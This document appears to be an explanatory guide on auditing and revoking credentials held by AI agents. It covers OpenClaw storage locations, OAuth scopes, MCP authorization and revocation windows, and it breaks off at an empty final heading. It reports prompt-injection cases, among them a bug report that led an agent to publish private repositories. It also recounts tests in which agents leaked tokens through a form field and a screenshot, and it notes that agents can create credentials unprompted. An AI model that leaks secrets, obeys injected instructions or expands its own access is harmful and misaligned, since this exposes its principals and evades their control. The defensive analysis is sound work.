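# AI agents that keep their own credentials: auditing and revoking delegated access

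## Credentials, and what changes when an agent keeps them

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses the steps. It reads a request, calls a tool, and uses the result to pick the next action. Agents answer mail, push code, run cloud servers and refund customers, mostly inside services run by other companies. Those services act only on requests that carry a credential, which is a key, token or password that the service accepts as proof of permission. Something has to store the credential between requests, and increasingly the agent does. Revoking access then depends on knowing which credentials the agent kept and reaching whoever can disable them.

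The issuer is the service that creates a credential and can invalidate it. The custodian is whoever stores the credential and can use or copy it. The principal is the person or organisation the agent acts for, and the operator is whoever runs the agent. A firm that runs its own assistant is both principal and operator. When someone signs up for a hosted assistant, they are the principal, and the hosting company is the operator and usually the custodian.

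### Passwords, keys, tokens and sessions

A password is a secret that a person types to prove that an account is theirs, and it normally gives access to the whole account. An API key does the same job for software that calls another program through an interface, or API. The account's owner creates the key, a long string of characters, on the issuer's settings page and copies it into the program that needs it. Keys vary widely in how much access they give. The payment company Stripe's guide *API keys* describes a "secret" key, which has unrestricted permissions on every Stripe API, and a "restricted" key, which has only the permissions its creator picked.

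A token is a string that an issuer gives a program, often after a user has approved the program's access. Many tokens follow OAuth, a standard that lets people give an application access without sharing their password. The issuer records the approval as a grant, from which it can create one token after another. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012) gives a sample reply from an issuer that contains an access token, a lifetime of 3,600 seconds and a refresh token. The program can later exchange the refresh token for a new access token, so it can keep acting long after the first hour.

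A session is the period of use that follows a login. The service gives the user's browser a session secret, usually in a cookie, and the browser presents it with every request until the user logs out or the session times out. *Session Management*, guidance from the US standards agency NIST, warns that access and refresh tokens can stay valid long after the session has ended and the user has left. Logging out does not revoke the tokens a program received during the session.

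Most of these strings are bearer credentials, which work for anyone who has a copy. Under the scheme that Jones and Hardt describe, the program puts the token in a line at the top of its request, after the word "Bearer". The server answers if the token is valid and covers the request, without checking who sent it. API keys are also bearer credentials, according to Google Cloud's *Best practices for managing API keys*, so a thief who copies one can do whatever its owner could. With a payment key, that includes creating charges and issuing refunds to oneself, as Stripe's *Protecting against compromised API keys* points out.

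An issuer can make a copied credential useless by tying a token to a cryptographic key that never leaves the owner's machine, or by accepting an API key only from certain network addresses. Agent software mostly doesn't use key-bound tokens. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source servers for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. Of those servers, 53% relied on fixed API keys or personal access tokens, and 8.5% used OAuth, which issues bearer tokens by default.

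### Deleting, rotating, expiring, revoking

People who want an agent's access to end tend to reach for whichever control is closest, and four different acts go by similar names.

Deleting one copy of a credential leaves the others in place. If a developer commits a key to a shared code repository and then removes it from the history, the key remains in colleagues' clones, in forks and in cached pages, and a single colleague who pushes from an old clone puts it back. GitHub's *Removing sensitive data from a repository* therefore advises revoking or rotating the secret first, after which the cleanup may not be worth the trouble. Many owners do neither. GitGuardian, which sells secret-detection tools, retested valid secrets it had found in public code in 2022 for *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026), and 64% still worked four years later. Wiping an agent's memory or uninstalling the agent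 likewise deletes only a copy of the credential, unless the software also contacts the issuer to revoke it.

Rotating a credential means creating a new value and invalidating the old one, and days can pass between the two steps. When a customer rotates a key in Stripe's dashboard, both keys can work for up to seven days, which gives the customer time to update its servers. That delay suits a planned replacement, but it is the wrong choice when a thief or a former employee has the old key, because they can keep using it. In that case, the customer can set the old key to expire immediately. Rotation also doesn't help if the cause of the leak remains, and Stripe warns that the new key may leak the same way. For example, if someone pastes the new key into the same file that the agent reads, the agent has the new key too.

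An issuer sets a credential's expiry date in advance, so nobody has to act when it arrives. Every copy then stops working at once, including copies nobody knew about. According to GitHub's *Token expiration and revocation*, the user access tokens that one type of connected app obtains last eight hours by default. The app then uses a refresh token to get another, and its owner can turn expiry off. A short lifetime therefore limits how long a copied access token works, but someone who also copied the refresh token can keep getting new ones.

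Revocation makes a credential or grant invalid before it would have expired. It also affects every copy, because the change happens at the issuer, where every copy is checked. Revoking a grant can invalidate many tokens at once. When a GitHub user withdraws an app's authorization, GitHub revokes every token associated with that authorization, so the user doesn't have to find them first. Anyone who finds a leaked GitHub token can also submit it without logging in, and GitHub will revoke it.

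Stripe's pages use both "expire" and "delete" for ending a key at the issuer, and Google's button also reads "delete", but the same word in an agent's settings may refer only to the agent's own copy. Revocation works only if the order reaches the issuer, and access ends only when the issuer's servers stop accepting the key. The revocation window is the time between the order and the last request that a server still accepts. Leon, in *Google API keys keep working after you delete them*, measured it for the security company Aikido by creating a Google API key, deleting it in Google's console and then sending three to five requests a second until none had succeeded for several minutes. Over ten trials the window ranged from almost 8 minutes to almost 23, with a median of about 16. The console no longer listed the key during that time. An attacker sending requests faster might have found a longer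 window, since Leon kept the request rate low and could not choose which servers answered.

Google can revoke some keys faster. Its service account keys, which belong to software rather than to people, stopped working in about five seconds. The company first closed Leon's report as something it would not fix, then reopened it on May 22, 2026 as a top-priority bug, so the 23-minute delay may not last. Still, a refused request is stronger evidence that a key no longer works than a message saying the key is gone.

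### The agent as custodian

Ordinary programs have stored keys for decades and have often leaked them, but an auditor can read a program's code to learn where a key goes. An agent chooses how to use a key while it runs. In *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, Zhou and Zhang (2026) trace much of the difficulty to the fact that the user states a goal and the agent picks the operations, and two routes to the same goal may touch different resources and call different services. An auditor can't tell from the agent's code which route it took on a particular run.

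Strangers can influence that choice because an agent reads web pages, incoming mail and bug reports as part of its work, and any of them can contain instructions that the model then follows. This attack is known as prompt injection. In a 2025 incident that Ganesan recounts, a malicious bug report in a public GitHub repository led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish their contents. The agent's token covered every repository the user could reach, so the attacker could get the private contents through the agent without copying the token.

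Agents also give away the credentials themselves. Kirk and Daly (2026), in *Phishing the agent*, tested OpenClaw, an open-source agent platform, for the identity company Okta. They told one agent to fill in an inquiry form on the website of an invented pie business. It typed its entire credential store into the email field: addresses, passwords, API keys and GitHub tokens. That agent ran on a small model without the usual safeguards, so the result is an extreme case. Another test used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and assumed that an attacker had taken over the Telegram account the owner used to give the agent orders. The agent agreed that showing a token in the chat would be unsafe and displayed it in a terminal window instead. The attacker then reset the agent, wiping its recent context, and asked for a screenshot of the desktop. The agent sent one that showed the token. Okta sells controls for this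 problem, and a handful of staged tests cannot establish how often agents fail, but these tests do show that a model's caution in one step may not carry over to the next.

The reset also matters for auditing. An agent relies on its own notes to report where a key went, but whoever controls the agent can edit or erase them, so an intruder could have changed the record. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) contrasts an ordinary application, which confines a secret to a secret store and a few trusted processes, with an agent, whose conversation history, logs, long-term memory, generated code and error reports can each retain a copy. Pasting a key into a chat window can leave copies in several of these places before the agent makes any requests.

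An agent can also acquire credentials that nobody gave it. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) counts one-time passwords that arrive by email among the credentials agents handle, so an agent with access to a mailbox can use it to get into other accounts. Some credentials can also be used to create new ones. Leon mentions an earlier finding that deleted Amazon cloud keys kept working for about four seconds, long enough to make new keys. When a programmer writes a program that creates credentials, that step is visible in the code, but an agent may create them because a task seemed to need it.

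The agent may then hand the new credential to a second agent. This creates a delegation chain, a sequence of grants from the principal through one or more agents to the one that acts. Zhou and Zhang observe that a delegated agent can keep working after the first agent has changed its plan, and that a message can stay queued after its approval is no longer valid. Stopping the first agent does not by itself stop the delegated agent or the queued message.

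### Friday at 17:00

Suppose a small firm runs an assistant that one employee set up. It holds five credentials.

| Credential | Issuer | What it allows | How the assistant got it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mail grant | Mail provider | Reading and sending mail from the employee's mailbox | The employee approved access in a browser |
| Code-host token | Code host | Changing the firm's code | The employee created it under a personal login and pasted it into the chat |
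| Cloud API key | Cloud provider | Running servers, reading stored files, creating further credentials | The employee copied it from the firm's account into a settings file |
| Payment key | Payment company | Refunding customers | The employee reused the key from the firm's billing script |
| Research token | Cloud provider | Reading stored files | The assistant created it with the cloud API key and gave it to a research sub-agent |

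When the employee leaves on Friday at 17:00, a manager disables the company login and collects the laptop. The assistant keeps working because it runs on a server and the manager has not yet told any of the four issuers to invalidate its credentials. Disabling the login may not help much. NIST notes that where staff sign in to outside services through a central login, the central session and the session at each service end independently. Three questions apply to this arrangement and to any replacement.

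The employee and the manager may both lack a complete list of the credentials. The employee knew of four, but never saw the research token, which appears in the cloud provider's records and perhaps in the assistant's notes. The mail grant is listed in the settings of an account that the manager may be unable to open.

Neither service's records separate the assistant's actions from those of other users of the same credentials. The code host records the assistant's changes under the employee's name, so it cannot tell the agent from the human, a problem Ganesan calls missing attribution. The payment company may log every request by key, as Stripe does, but the billing script uses the same key, so its refunds look the same as the assistant's. Such sharing is common. Control Institute's *AI Agent Identity vs. Shared API Keys* summarises a Postman survey of nearly 9,000 developers, architects and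 executives, which found that about three in ten organisations let agents use the same credentials as other software, and about four in ten had not worked out how to handle agent credentials.

The employee could have revoked the mail grant and the code-host token before leaving. The firm can revoke the payment key, but this will break its billing script until someone installs a new key. The firm can also revoke the cloud API key, but this will revoke the research token only if the cloud provider ties a new credential to the one used to create it.

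## Finding every credential the agent holds

Nobody can revoke a credential they don't know about, so the work starts with an inventory. The searcher should go through configuration files, environment variables, token stores, memory and instruction files, transcripts, logs, backups, and sub-agents, in that order, and then look for credentials the agent created itself. For each credential, the searcher should note which account it opens and identify it by its name at the issuer or its last few characters, because recording the full key would create another copy to protect.

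OpenClaw is a good example because its developers publish a map of the files it uses. In May 2026, it kept its credentials for model providers in a text file, `auth-profiles.json`. It now keeps them in a database, so someone following a guide from that spring could open the old file, find no keys and wrongly conclude that the agent has none.

### Configuration files, environment variables and token stores

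People often paste keys into configuration files because setup guides tell them to. *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP*, published in 2025 by the security company Trail of Bits, describes long-lived keys stored in plaintext by several MCP tools, including the official servers for GitLab, Postgres and Google Maps. On macOS, any user or program on the computer could read the file where the Claude Desktop app kept such keys. A community-built server for the design tool Figma wrote the user's token to a file that any user of the machine could read and, on some systems, change. An attacker who can change that file can swap in a token for their own account, and the victim then saves private designs to the attacker's account. The inventory should therefore record which account each token opens.

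Trail of Bits gave examples but did not measure how common the problem was. GitGuardian later found 24,008 different secrets in MCP-related configuration files on public GitHub, 2,117 of them valid.

OpenClaw keeps its own files in `.openclaw`, a folder in the user's home directory. OpenClaw's *Secrets, storage, and logs* advises owners to assume that anything in that folder may contain secrets. The gateway in the table below is the long-running process that controls the agent.

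| Location inside `.openclaw` | Credentials it can contain |
|---|---|
| `openclaw.json` | Gateway tokens, model-provider keys, tokens for Slack and other chat apps |
| `.env` | Keys that OpenClaw loads as environment variables |
| `credentials/` | WhatsApp login data, older OAuth tokens |
| `state/openclaw.sqlite` | Access and refresh tokens for MCP servers |
| `openclaw-agent.sqlite`, one per agent | Model-provider credentials, plus transcripts |
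| `codex-home/`, one per agent | Account data for the coding agent Codex |
| `sandboxes/` | Copies of files that the agent read or wrote in an isolated workspace |

Kirk and Daly note that the agent can read its own configuration file. It can also open any other plaintext file that its file or shell tools can reach. Searching this folder misses keys in other programs' settings, such as the file the Figma server wrote.

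An environment variable is a named value that a program receives from whatever started it. OpenClaw can take keys from the gateway's environment, `.env`, a block in its configuration file or the user's login shell. It ignores model-provider keys in a project's own `.env` file, so that a downloaded project can't switch the agent to an attacker's account. Any such key is still in the file, though, and the agent may be able to read it. Searching files also misses values that a running program has already loaded, so the search has to cover running processes too. According to OpenClaw's *Shared secret store and egress proxy*, an agent run keeps the stored values it loaded for its first command, even if the owner deletes them during the run.

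Software puts credentials in token stores after a login. These include OpenClaw's databases, the operating system's keychain and the browser profile. A search of text files will skip most of these stores. *OpenClaw Threat Model* (Huang, 2026) lists the browser profile's cookies and cached credentials among the data at risk. The inventory should also cover entries that the agent can reach but never saved. In one of Kirk and Daly's tests, the agent could fetch a Wi-Fi password and send it to an attacker over Telegram because the user had earlier clicked "always allow" for some items in the macOS keychain.

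### Notes, transcripts, logs and backups

OpenClaw agents take standing instructions from text files such as `AGENTS.md` and `TOOLS.md`, and write long-term memory and daily notes to other text files. A user may have put a password in one of these files so that the agent would remember it. Scanning tools find many API keys by their format, but an ordinary password has no fixed format, so someone has to read the files. Reading them still won't reveal credentials that the agent or an intruder has since erased.

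Transcripts contain what people pasted into the chat and what the agent's tools returned. Trail of Bits found that two AI code editors, Cursor and Windsurf, saved conversations in files that every user of the machine could read. OpenClaw keeps transcripts in the agent's database and in older `.jsonl` files, so a thorough search covers both. OpenClaw also removes text that looks like a secret from transcripts and logs. In February, Huang described a setting that turned this redaction off for logs, but OpenClaw's current documentation says owners can't disable it. It also warns that transcripts can still include pasted secrets. A search limited to the formats that the redaction recognises will probably miss the same secrets the redaction missed.

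The chat service may have its own transcript. When Kirk and Daly asked an agent to set up a scheduled job on X, the agent requested the user's login details through a Telegram bot. Telegram does not encrypt those chats end to end, so it would have received a copy of the login details that searching the user's computer would not reveal.

OpenClaw's gateway logs can contain error messages, web addresses and summaries of tool use. Some services accept a key as part of the web address, so a logged address may include one. Searching only the current log misses older log files and anything the operator forwards to a separate logging service.

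Backups can restore a deleted key. Trail of Bits warns that automatic backup tools may copy configuration files to cloud storage, where the provider can read them. Auth0's *OpenClaw's Credential Problem Is Not a Secrets Problem* reports that deleted keys survived in `.bak` files, but it doesn't show the files, and Auth0 sells a competing way to store tokens. OpenClaw's *Runtime model* tells owners to treat backups and copied configurations as live secrets until they delete or isolate them. Searching known backups still misses a colleague's copy or an old disk image.

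One key can turn up in many places. GitGuardian analysed data from 6,943 machines compromised by Shai-Hulud 2, a 2025 attack on software packages, and counted 294,842 occurrences of 33,185 different secrets, an average of nearly nine per secret. Automated build servers made up 59% of the machines, so the average may differ on personal laptops, but a search that stops at the first copy of a key could still miss others.

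### Sub-agents and credentials the agent created

OpenClaw gives each agent a separate folder and database, so the searcher has to repeat the search for every agent. Its logs record a sub-agent's actions together with the session that started the sub-agent, so the searcher can trace one to the other. Some sub-agents run in other programs, such as Claude Code, that build their own environment and files. The local search misses any sub-agent on a server that the operator doesn't control.

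A search may also find no trace of a credential that the agent created, because the agent can pass a new key on without saving it. The issuer's records are a better source, so the searcher should open the account page of every issuer already in the inventory and compare the keys, tokens and connected apps listed there with the inventory. Any entry that nobody recognises and that dates from after the agent got access needs an explanation. If a newly found credential can create others, the searcher should repeat the check until nothing new appears.

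An agent with access to a mailbox can also open accounts at services nobody thought to check. Sign-up confirmations and security notices in the mailbox may reveal these accounts, unless the agent deleted the messages. Issuers' lists have gaps too, as Leon's test showed with a deleted Google key.

### What OpenClaw's secret references and audit cover

OpenClaw lets owners replace a key in its configuration with a reference to an environment variable, a separate file, an entry in its secret store, or a command that fetches the key from a password manager. OpenClaw loads the real value into memory when it starts. OpenClaw's *Secrets management* still describes these secret references as an addition to plaintext storage, and owners have to opt in for each credential.

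A reference removes the key from the configuration file, so an agent that reads the file sees only the pointer. Any plaintext copies elsewhere remain, and the real key is still in the memory of the OpenClaw process. According to the project's documentation, references don't isolate one process from another. For model-provider keys behind a reference, current versions pass a placeholder through most of the software and substitute the real key shortly before the request leaves, so there are fewer places where the key can end up.

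Some credentials can't be replaced with references. The May version of OpenClaw's *SecretRef credential surface* excluded OAuth refresh tokens, WhatsApp login data, some webhook tokens and, in general, anything OpenClaw itself creates or renews. An owner who has moved every supported key to references may therefore still have a refresh token on disk.

The secret store has two modes, and the inventory should record which one applies to each value. Nobody can read a "protected" value back after saving it, and by default OpenClaw does not pass it to the commands the agent runs. An "agent-readable" value goes to many of those commands in plaintext, and the agent can print it, send it or save it elsewhere.

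The built-in check is a command, `openclaw secrets audit --check`. As OpenClaw's *Secrets operations and behavior* explains, it looks for plaintext in `openclaw.json`, the model credentials in the agent databases, `.env` files and the generated `models.json` files. It also reports:

- references that OpenClaw can't resolve
- stored credentials that override a reference
- plaintext duplicates of values in the secret store
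- leftovers from older storage formats

By default the audit skips the commands that fetch keys from password managers, because running them could have side effects. An owner can add `--allow-exec` to run them. The audit recognises sensitive web-request headers by words such as "token" and "secret" in their names, so it can miss a key in a header with an unusual name. It doesn't scan transcripts, logs, backups or sandbox copies.

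A clean result means only that the audit found no plaintext in those files and no broken references. A key behind a working reference passes, although the agent can still use it and the issuer still accepts it. OpenClaw's developers designed the command to check whether an owner has finished moving keys out of plaintext, which it does reasonably well, but it doesn't list what the agent can do.

### Copies that other people already have

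Searching the owner's machines won't find stolen copies of a credential. In early 2026, attackers targeted OpenClaw users through skills, which are add-ons that teach an agent new tasks. The security company Koi checked all 2,857 skills on ClawHub, OpenClaw's public marketplace, and found 341 malicious ones, 335 of them from one campaign (*ClawHavoc*, 2026). By February 16, the marketplace had grown to more than 10,700 skills, and Koi had counted 824 malicious ones.

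Most of these skills looked like cryptocurrency tools, video utilities or updaters, and came with instructions to install a "prerequisite" first. On a Mac, the prerequisite was Atomic Stealer, malware that steals keychain passwords, browser data, Telegram sessions, cryptocurrency wallets and SSH keys for remote servers. The Windows version could record keystrokes and capture API keys.

Auth0 writes that nearly all the skills mainly targeted the plaintext `.env` file in the agent's folder. Koi's original analysis describes only one that read this file directly, a fake weather tool that sent the contents to an outside web address. If Auth0 were right, replacing the keys in `.env` would repair most of the damage. If Koi's analysis is right, someone who followed a malicious skill's installation steps has to list every credential on the computer, including browser logins the agent never used.

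Other services can also expose credentials that agents gave them. On January 31, 2026, the security company Wiz told the maintainer of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, that anyone could read and change its database. According to Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook*, the exposed data included 1.5 million agent tokens belonging to about 17,000 human owners. The token count overstates the number of active agents because anyone could register agents in bulk with a simple script. Each token gave full control of one Moltbook account but did not give access to the owner's email or code.

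For an inventory, Wiz's more serious find was 4,060 private conversations, some of which contained working-format keys for other services, including OpenAI keys in plaintext. An owner could have searched every file on their own machine without learning that Moltbook had a copy of their keys. Moltbook closed the last hole about three hours after Wiz first made contact. That protected the database, but the OpenAI keys still had to be revoked at OpenAI. Wiz deleted the data it had accessed, but another researcher, Jameson O'Reilly, had found the same flaw independently, and others may have too.

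Public code is another source of stolen copies. GitGuardian counted 28.65 million new secrets in public GitHub commits during 2025, 34% more than the year before. *The State of Secrets Sprawl Report 2026* (GitGuardian, 2026) found that 77% of valid secrets leaked in 2025 still worked, as did 70% of those from 2024, 66% from 2023 and a slightly smaller share from 2022. An old key in the inventory should therefore count as active until its issuer confirms otherwise. Automatic testing won't settle every case, because about 46% of critical secrets have no validation check from the vendor (GitGuardian, 2026).

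### Asking the agent

Asking the agent what credentials it holds, instead of searching for them, sometimes works. Kirk and Daly asked an OpenClaw agent to review how its configuration handled secrets, and it accurately identified the model API keys, listed the OAuth scopes and matched the Telegram bots to OpenClaw. This was a single test of one configuration, but it suggests that an agent can save a searcher time.

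Asking an agent what credentials it holds can also create new copies of them. When Kirk and Daly asked another agent for a Gmail refresh token, it posted the token in Telegram and then warned the user to revoke it. In the pie-shop test, nobody had asked about credentials; the agent's instructions only mentioned a credential tool. Anyone who asks an agent should request names and locations, never values, and should treat the answer as a list of places to check.

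An honest agent can still give an incomplete list of its credentials. OpenClaw's *Secrets* describes a tool that shows the agent the names, permitted websites and update times of entries in the secret store. The tool doesn't cover tokens in other databases or copies in backups, and sub-agents can't use it. After a reset, such as the one in Kirk and Daly's screenshot test, the agent can report even less.

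An agent's claim that it deleted a credential needs the same caution. OpenClaw's tool lets the agent delete an entry from the store, but the entry stays in the database for up to 30 days before OpenClaw purges it. The agent could truthfully report a successful deletion while a copy survives in a transcript and the issuer still accepts the key. Kirk and Daly did not test whether agents also report deletions that never happened, and measurements of how often they do are hard to find. Even if such false reports were rare, an agent's report could not replace an audit, because the agent cannot see most of the places where copies survive. The searcher has to check the files for copies and check with the issuer whether the key is still valid.

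### The inventory for the firm's assistant

The manager of the small firm can now search the server where the departed employee's assistant is still running. Suppose the manager finds the following in the files, transcripts and issuers' records.

| Credential | Issuer | Grantor | Copies | Expiry | Who can revoke |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mail grant | Mail provider | Employee, in a browser | Access and refresh tokens in the assistant's database; server backup | Access token after one hour; no date found for the refresh token | Employee; the firm's mail administrator, if the firm manages the mailbox |
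| Code-host token | Code host | Employee, under a personal login | Chat transcript; chat service; server backup | Unknown without the employee's login | Employee; possibly anyone with a copy |
| Cloud API key | Cloud provider | Employee, from the firm's account | Settings file; running process; server backup | None | The firm's cloud administrator |
| Payment key | Payment company | Employee, by reusing the billing script's key | Billing script; assistant's settings; backups of both | None | The firm's payment administrator |
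| Research token | Cloud provider | Assistant, using the cloud API key | Sub-agent's files and transcript | In the cloud provider's records | The firm's cloud administrator |

If the code host is GitHub, the manager can revoke the code-host token without the employee's personal login by reporting it as leaked. The report requires the full token, which is in the transcripts, so the manager should submit it before cleaning them up. The mail grant can't be revoked this way. If the mailbox is a personal account, the manager needs the employee's help.

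## Limiting access with OAuth scopes and short-lived tokens

Only one of the five credentials in the inventory, the mail grant, came through OAuth. The provider therefore has a record of the employee's approval, which someone can later cancel. This makes OAuth a better starting point than a pasted key, although the employee had less control over the permission than the consent screen may have suggested.

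### How the assistant got into the mailbox

For example, Google's *OAuth 2.0 for Desktop Apps* describes the procedure for software on a user's own machine, including command-line tools and background scripts. The procedure for web servers is similar.

1. The assistant generates a random string of 43 to 128 characters, the code verifier, and computes a hash of it, the code challenge. Nobody can work back from the hash to the string.
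2. The assistant opens the employee's browser at Google's authorization page. The web address includes the assistant's client ID (which identifies the app to Google), the scopes it wants, the code challenge and a return address where the assistant is listening.
3. The employee logs in to Google and sees the assistant's name and a summary of the requested scopes. The employee can accept all of them, some or none.
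4. Google sends the browser to the return address with an authorization code.
5. The assistant sends Google the code and the original verifier. Google hashes the verifier and compares the result with the challenge from step 2, so another program that intercepted the code couldn't use it. The name for this check is PKCE.
6. Google replies with an access token, its remaining lifetime, a refresh token and a list of the scopes the employee accepted.

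Afterwards, Google has the grant, which covers this employee, client ID and set of scopes. The assistant has its client ID, the access token and the refresh token. The browser has only the employee's Google login, which the assistant never receives. The employee has no new secret to look after, but also no token to hand to the manager when they leave.

The assistant attaches the access token to every mail request, but sends the refresh token only to Google's token server. The assistant can get the next access token without anyone's approval, so it can keep working while the employee is asleep or after the employee has left the firm.

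The core OAuth standard has no rule on when refresh tokens expire and calls them only "typically long-lasting" (Watson, 2025). The IETF, which publishes the OAuth standards, was still working on a draft about this in May 2026. According to the integration company Unified.to, Google's refresh tokens stop working after six months without use, a limit that an assistant checking mail every morning will never reach. Tokens that include Gmail scopes also stop working when the user changes their password.

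If the firm controls the mailbox, resetting its password should cut off the assistant under the password rule. But Google's *Increased account security via OAuth 2.0 token revocation* (2016), which announced automatic revocation for mail scopes, exempted some apps, including those from its business marketplace. The manager should still check that the grant has been revoked.

### What a scope can and cannot limit

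A scope is a label for a kind of operation. Google offers more than a dozen for Gmail, and four matter most for an assistant that answers customers:

- `gmail.send` lets it send mail.
- `gmail.readonly` lets it view messages and settings.
- `gmail.modify` lets it read, compose and send, but not delete messages permanently without going through the trash.
- `https://mail.google.com/` lets it do everything, including permanent deletion.

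The first two scopes together are enough for reading and replying to mail. Google tells developers to request the last one only if their app must delete mail immediately and permanently, but Google's *Restricted Scopes* also lists it as the scope for any use of IMAP, SMTP or POP3, the standard mail protocols. An assistant built on an ordinary mail library therefore needs permission to delete mail permanently, even if it never deletes a message.

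Even the narrow scopes cover a lot. `gmail.readonly` applies to the whole mailbox, including old contracts and the one-time passwords that other services send.

Suppose the employee wants the assistant to reply only to this customer, and only today. The `gmail.send` scope lets the assistant reply, but no Gmail scope can limit the recipient, conversation, date or number of messages. The same permission therefore lets the assistant write to every customer, or to a stranger whose web page told it to. Google's time-based access can help with the time limit, because the refresh token expires after a period the user agreed to, but only some products offer it. Everywhere else, the employee has to remember to revoke the grant that evening.

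Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, argue that a longer list of labels would not solve this problem, because the issuer fixes a token's contents when it creates the token, while an agent can come up with actions that nobody listed beforehand. They want rules that, for example, let an agent edit proposals but not budgets, or read a mailbox only from inside the company network. Their system stores such rules as relationships between users, agents and resources, and checks them at each request.

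That is a fair criticism of scopes, but OAuth doesn't prevent a service from applying stricter rules. As Ibrahim and Li acknowledge, the service that receives the request still makes the final decision. A mail provider could let users restrict an app to one recipient and check each outgoing message against that rule. The provider would have to add this setting itself, because a better token format would not supply it.

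Choosing scopes automatically has a similar limit. Zhou and Zhang describe a system that compares the meaning of a task with the available scopes and issues a token with the closest match. This could keep a busy user from approving too much access, but it depends on a model's judgement and can't select a narrower permission than the service offers.

### Extensions that make tokens narrower

Four additions to OAuth deal with parts of this problem.

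Rich authorization requests replace the scope label with structured data. Instead of `gmail.send`, an assistant might send something like this invented example:

```
{ "type": "send_mail",
  "recipient": "customer@example.com",
  "valid_until": "2026-12-04T23:59:00Z" }
```

The consent screen could then show the recipient and deadline. This works only if the provider has defined such a request and enforces each field. Payment services have more reason to do so than mail providers, since an amount and a payee are easy to define.

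Resource indicators let a program name the server for which it wants a token. The issuer records that server as the token's audience, and other servers should refuse the token. The audience therefore limits where the token works, in addition to the scope's limits on the kind of operation. If an assistant sends a token to a malicious tool server, the operator of that server can't use it elsewhere. The audience doesn't stop the assistant itself from misusing the token at the right server.

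A sender-constrained token works only for a program that can prove it has a certain cryptographic key. Google supports one version, DPoP. The assistant creates a key pair and, for each request to the token server, signs a short statement containing the request's address, the time and a unique identifier. Google ties the refresh token to that key and rejects requests without a matching signature, so a refresh token copied from a backup is useless without the key.

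Google's access tokens remain bearer tokens even with DPoP. Google recommends keeping the DPoP private key in hardware that prevents its export. If the assistant keeps the key in the same folder as the token, an attacker who copies the folder gets both. An attacker who controls the assistant through prompt injection doesn't need to copy either, because the assistant will sign the attacker's requests.

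Token exchange lets a program present one token to the issuer and receive another, perhaps with fewer scopes or a different audience. The new token can identify both the employee and the assistant acting for them, which would help with the missing attribution in the code host's records. Token exchange is most useful when one agent hands work to another.

### What the Model Context Protocol requires

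Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), so its rules determine which of these protections they are likely to get. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) and *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026), both from the July 2026 revision, set the following requirements for servers that use MCP's authorization scheme.

| Mechanism | Status in the July 2026 revision |
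|---|---|
| PKCE | Required |
| Resource indicators | Required of clients, the programs that connect to MCP servers |
| Audience check | Required of servers |
| New refresh token at each use | Required of issuers, for apps that can't keep a secret |
| Short-lived access tokens | Recommended, with no figure given |
| Rich authorization requests, DPoP, token exchange | Not in the list of standards |
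| Revocation endpoint, introspection | Not in the list of standards |

Replacing the refresh token each time the assistant uses it also stops older copies in backups and transcripts from working.

The scheme is optional. According to the specification, MCP servers that run as local programs and exchange text directly with the agent should not use it and should take credentials from their environment instead. This exception covers many of the tools people install on their own computers, which leaves the problem of plaintext keys that Trail of Bits found. A client must name the target server even if the issuer ignores the field, so audience limits also depend on the issuer.

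Permissions can also grow over time. When an agent lacks a scope, the MCP server can refuse the request and name the required scope. The client should then request that scope along with all those it requested before, so that other tasks don't lose permissions they need. But no step removes a scope when its task ends. An agent that needed to write files once in March may still be able to in December. The user approves each increase but may not notice how many permissions the agent has accumulated.

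An MCP server must not pass the agent's token on to another service. If the assistant reads mail through an MCP server, it has a token for that server, and the server has a separate token for the mailbox. This is good practice, but it means the inventory must also track the server as a credential holder. Revoking the assistant's token stops the assistant from using the server, but the server can still access the mailbox until someone revokes the mail grant too. *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) notes more broadly that a typical deployment may cross several services and organisations.

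The July revision also covers the credentials that identify the agent software itself. A client must now store them under the name of the issuer that created them and must not send them to any other issuer (Model Context Protocol (2026)). This should make an inventory easier, because the client must record the issuer of each one.

### Revoking a token and checking whether it still works

A user can revoke Google access from the account's settings page. A program can do it by sending the token to a revocation endpoint, a web address that handles requests to invalidate tokens. *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) defines the standard behaviour. The intended use is uninstalling, where a program should tell the issuer to cancel its tokens before the user removes it, so that no forgotten grant remains.

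When a program asks an issuer to revoke its access, the refresh token is usually the safer one to submit. Every issuer that follows the standard must be able to revoke refresh tokens, but revoking access tokens is only recommended. If the program submits the refresh token, the issuer should also invalidate the access tokens from the same grant, where it can. If the program submits only the access token, the issuer may leave the refresh token working, and the program can use it to get a new access token straight away. Google is an exception because it revokes both tokens in either case.

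A success message doesn't prove that a token has been revoked. Under the standard, the issuer replies with HTTP status 200 whether it has just revoked the token or has never seen it. Lodderstedt and colleagues reason that an invalid token doesn't need revoking. But someone who pastes a token with a missing character gets a success message while the real token keeps working.

Normally only the program that received a token can revoke it this way. It has to authenticate itself, or give its client ID if it can't keep a secret. But Google's sample request contains only the token, so the manager may be able to end the mail grant without the employee, even if the mailbox is a personal account, by taking the refresh token from the assistant's database and submitting it to Google. As with the code-host token, the manager would have to do this before deleting the copies.

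After an issuer revokes a token, the servers that receive the assistant's requests have to find out. Some issuers use tokens that are just reference numbers. The server has to look up what each one permits, and the lookup also shows whether the token is still valid. Other issuers use self-contained tokens, which include the user, scopes and expiry time along with the issuer's digital signature. A server can check the signature and expiry time without contacting anyone, which is fast and keeps the service running when the issuer is down. But revoking a self-contained token doesn't change anything in it, so the server may keep accepting it until it expires.

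*OAuth 2.0 Token Introspection* (Richer, 2015) defines a standard way for a server to check whether a token is active. The server sends the token to the issuer, which replies that it is active or inactive. For an active token, the reply can include the scopes, the expiry time, the user who authorised it and the program that received it, all of which are useful in an audit log. For an inactive token, the issuer should not give a reason, so the server can't tell whether the token was revoked, expired or never existed.

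The issuer must also authenticate anyone who queries its introspection endpoint, since attackers could otherwise use it to test guessed tokens. The manager therefore probably can't use introspection to check the assistant's token. Sending a harmless request to the mail service is a more practical test.

### How long a revoked token survives

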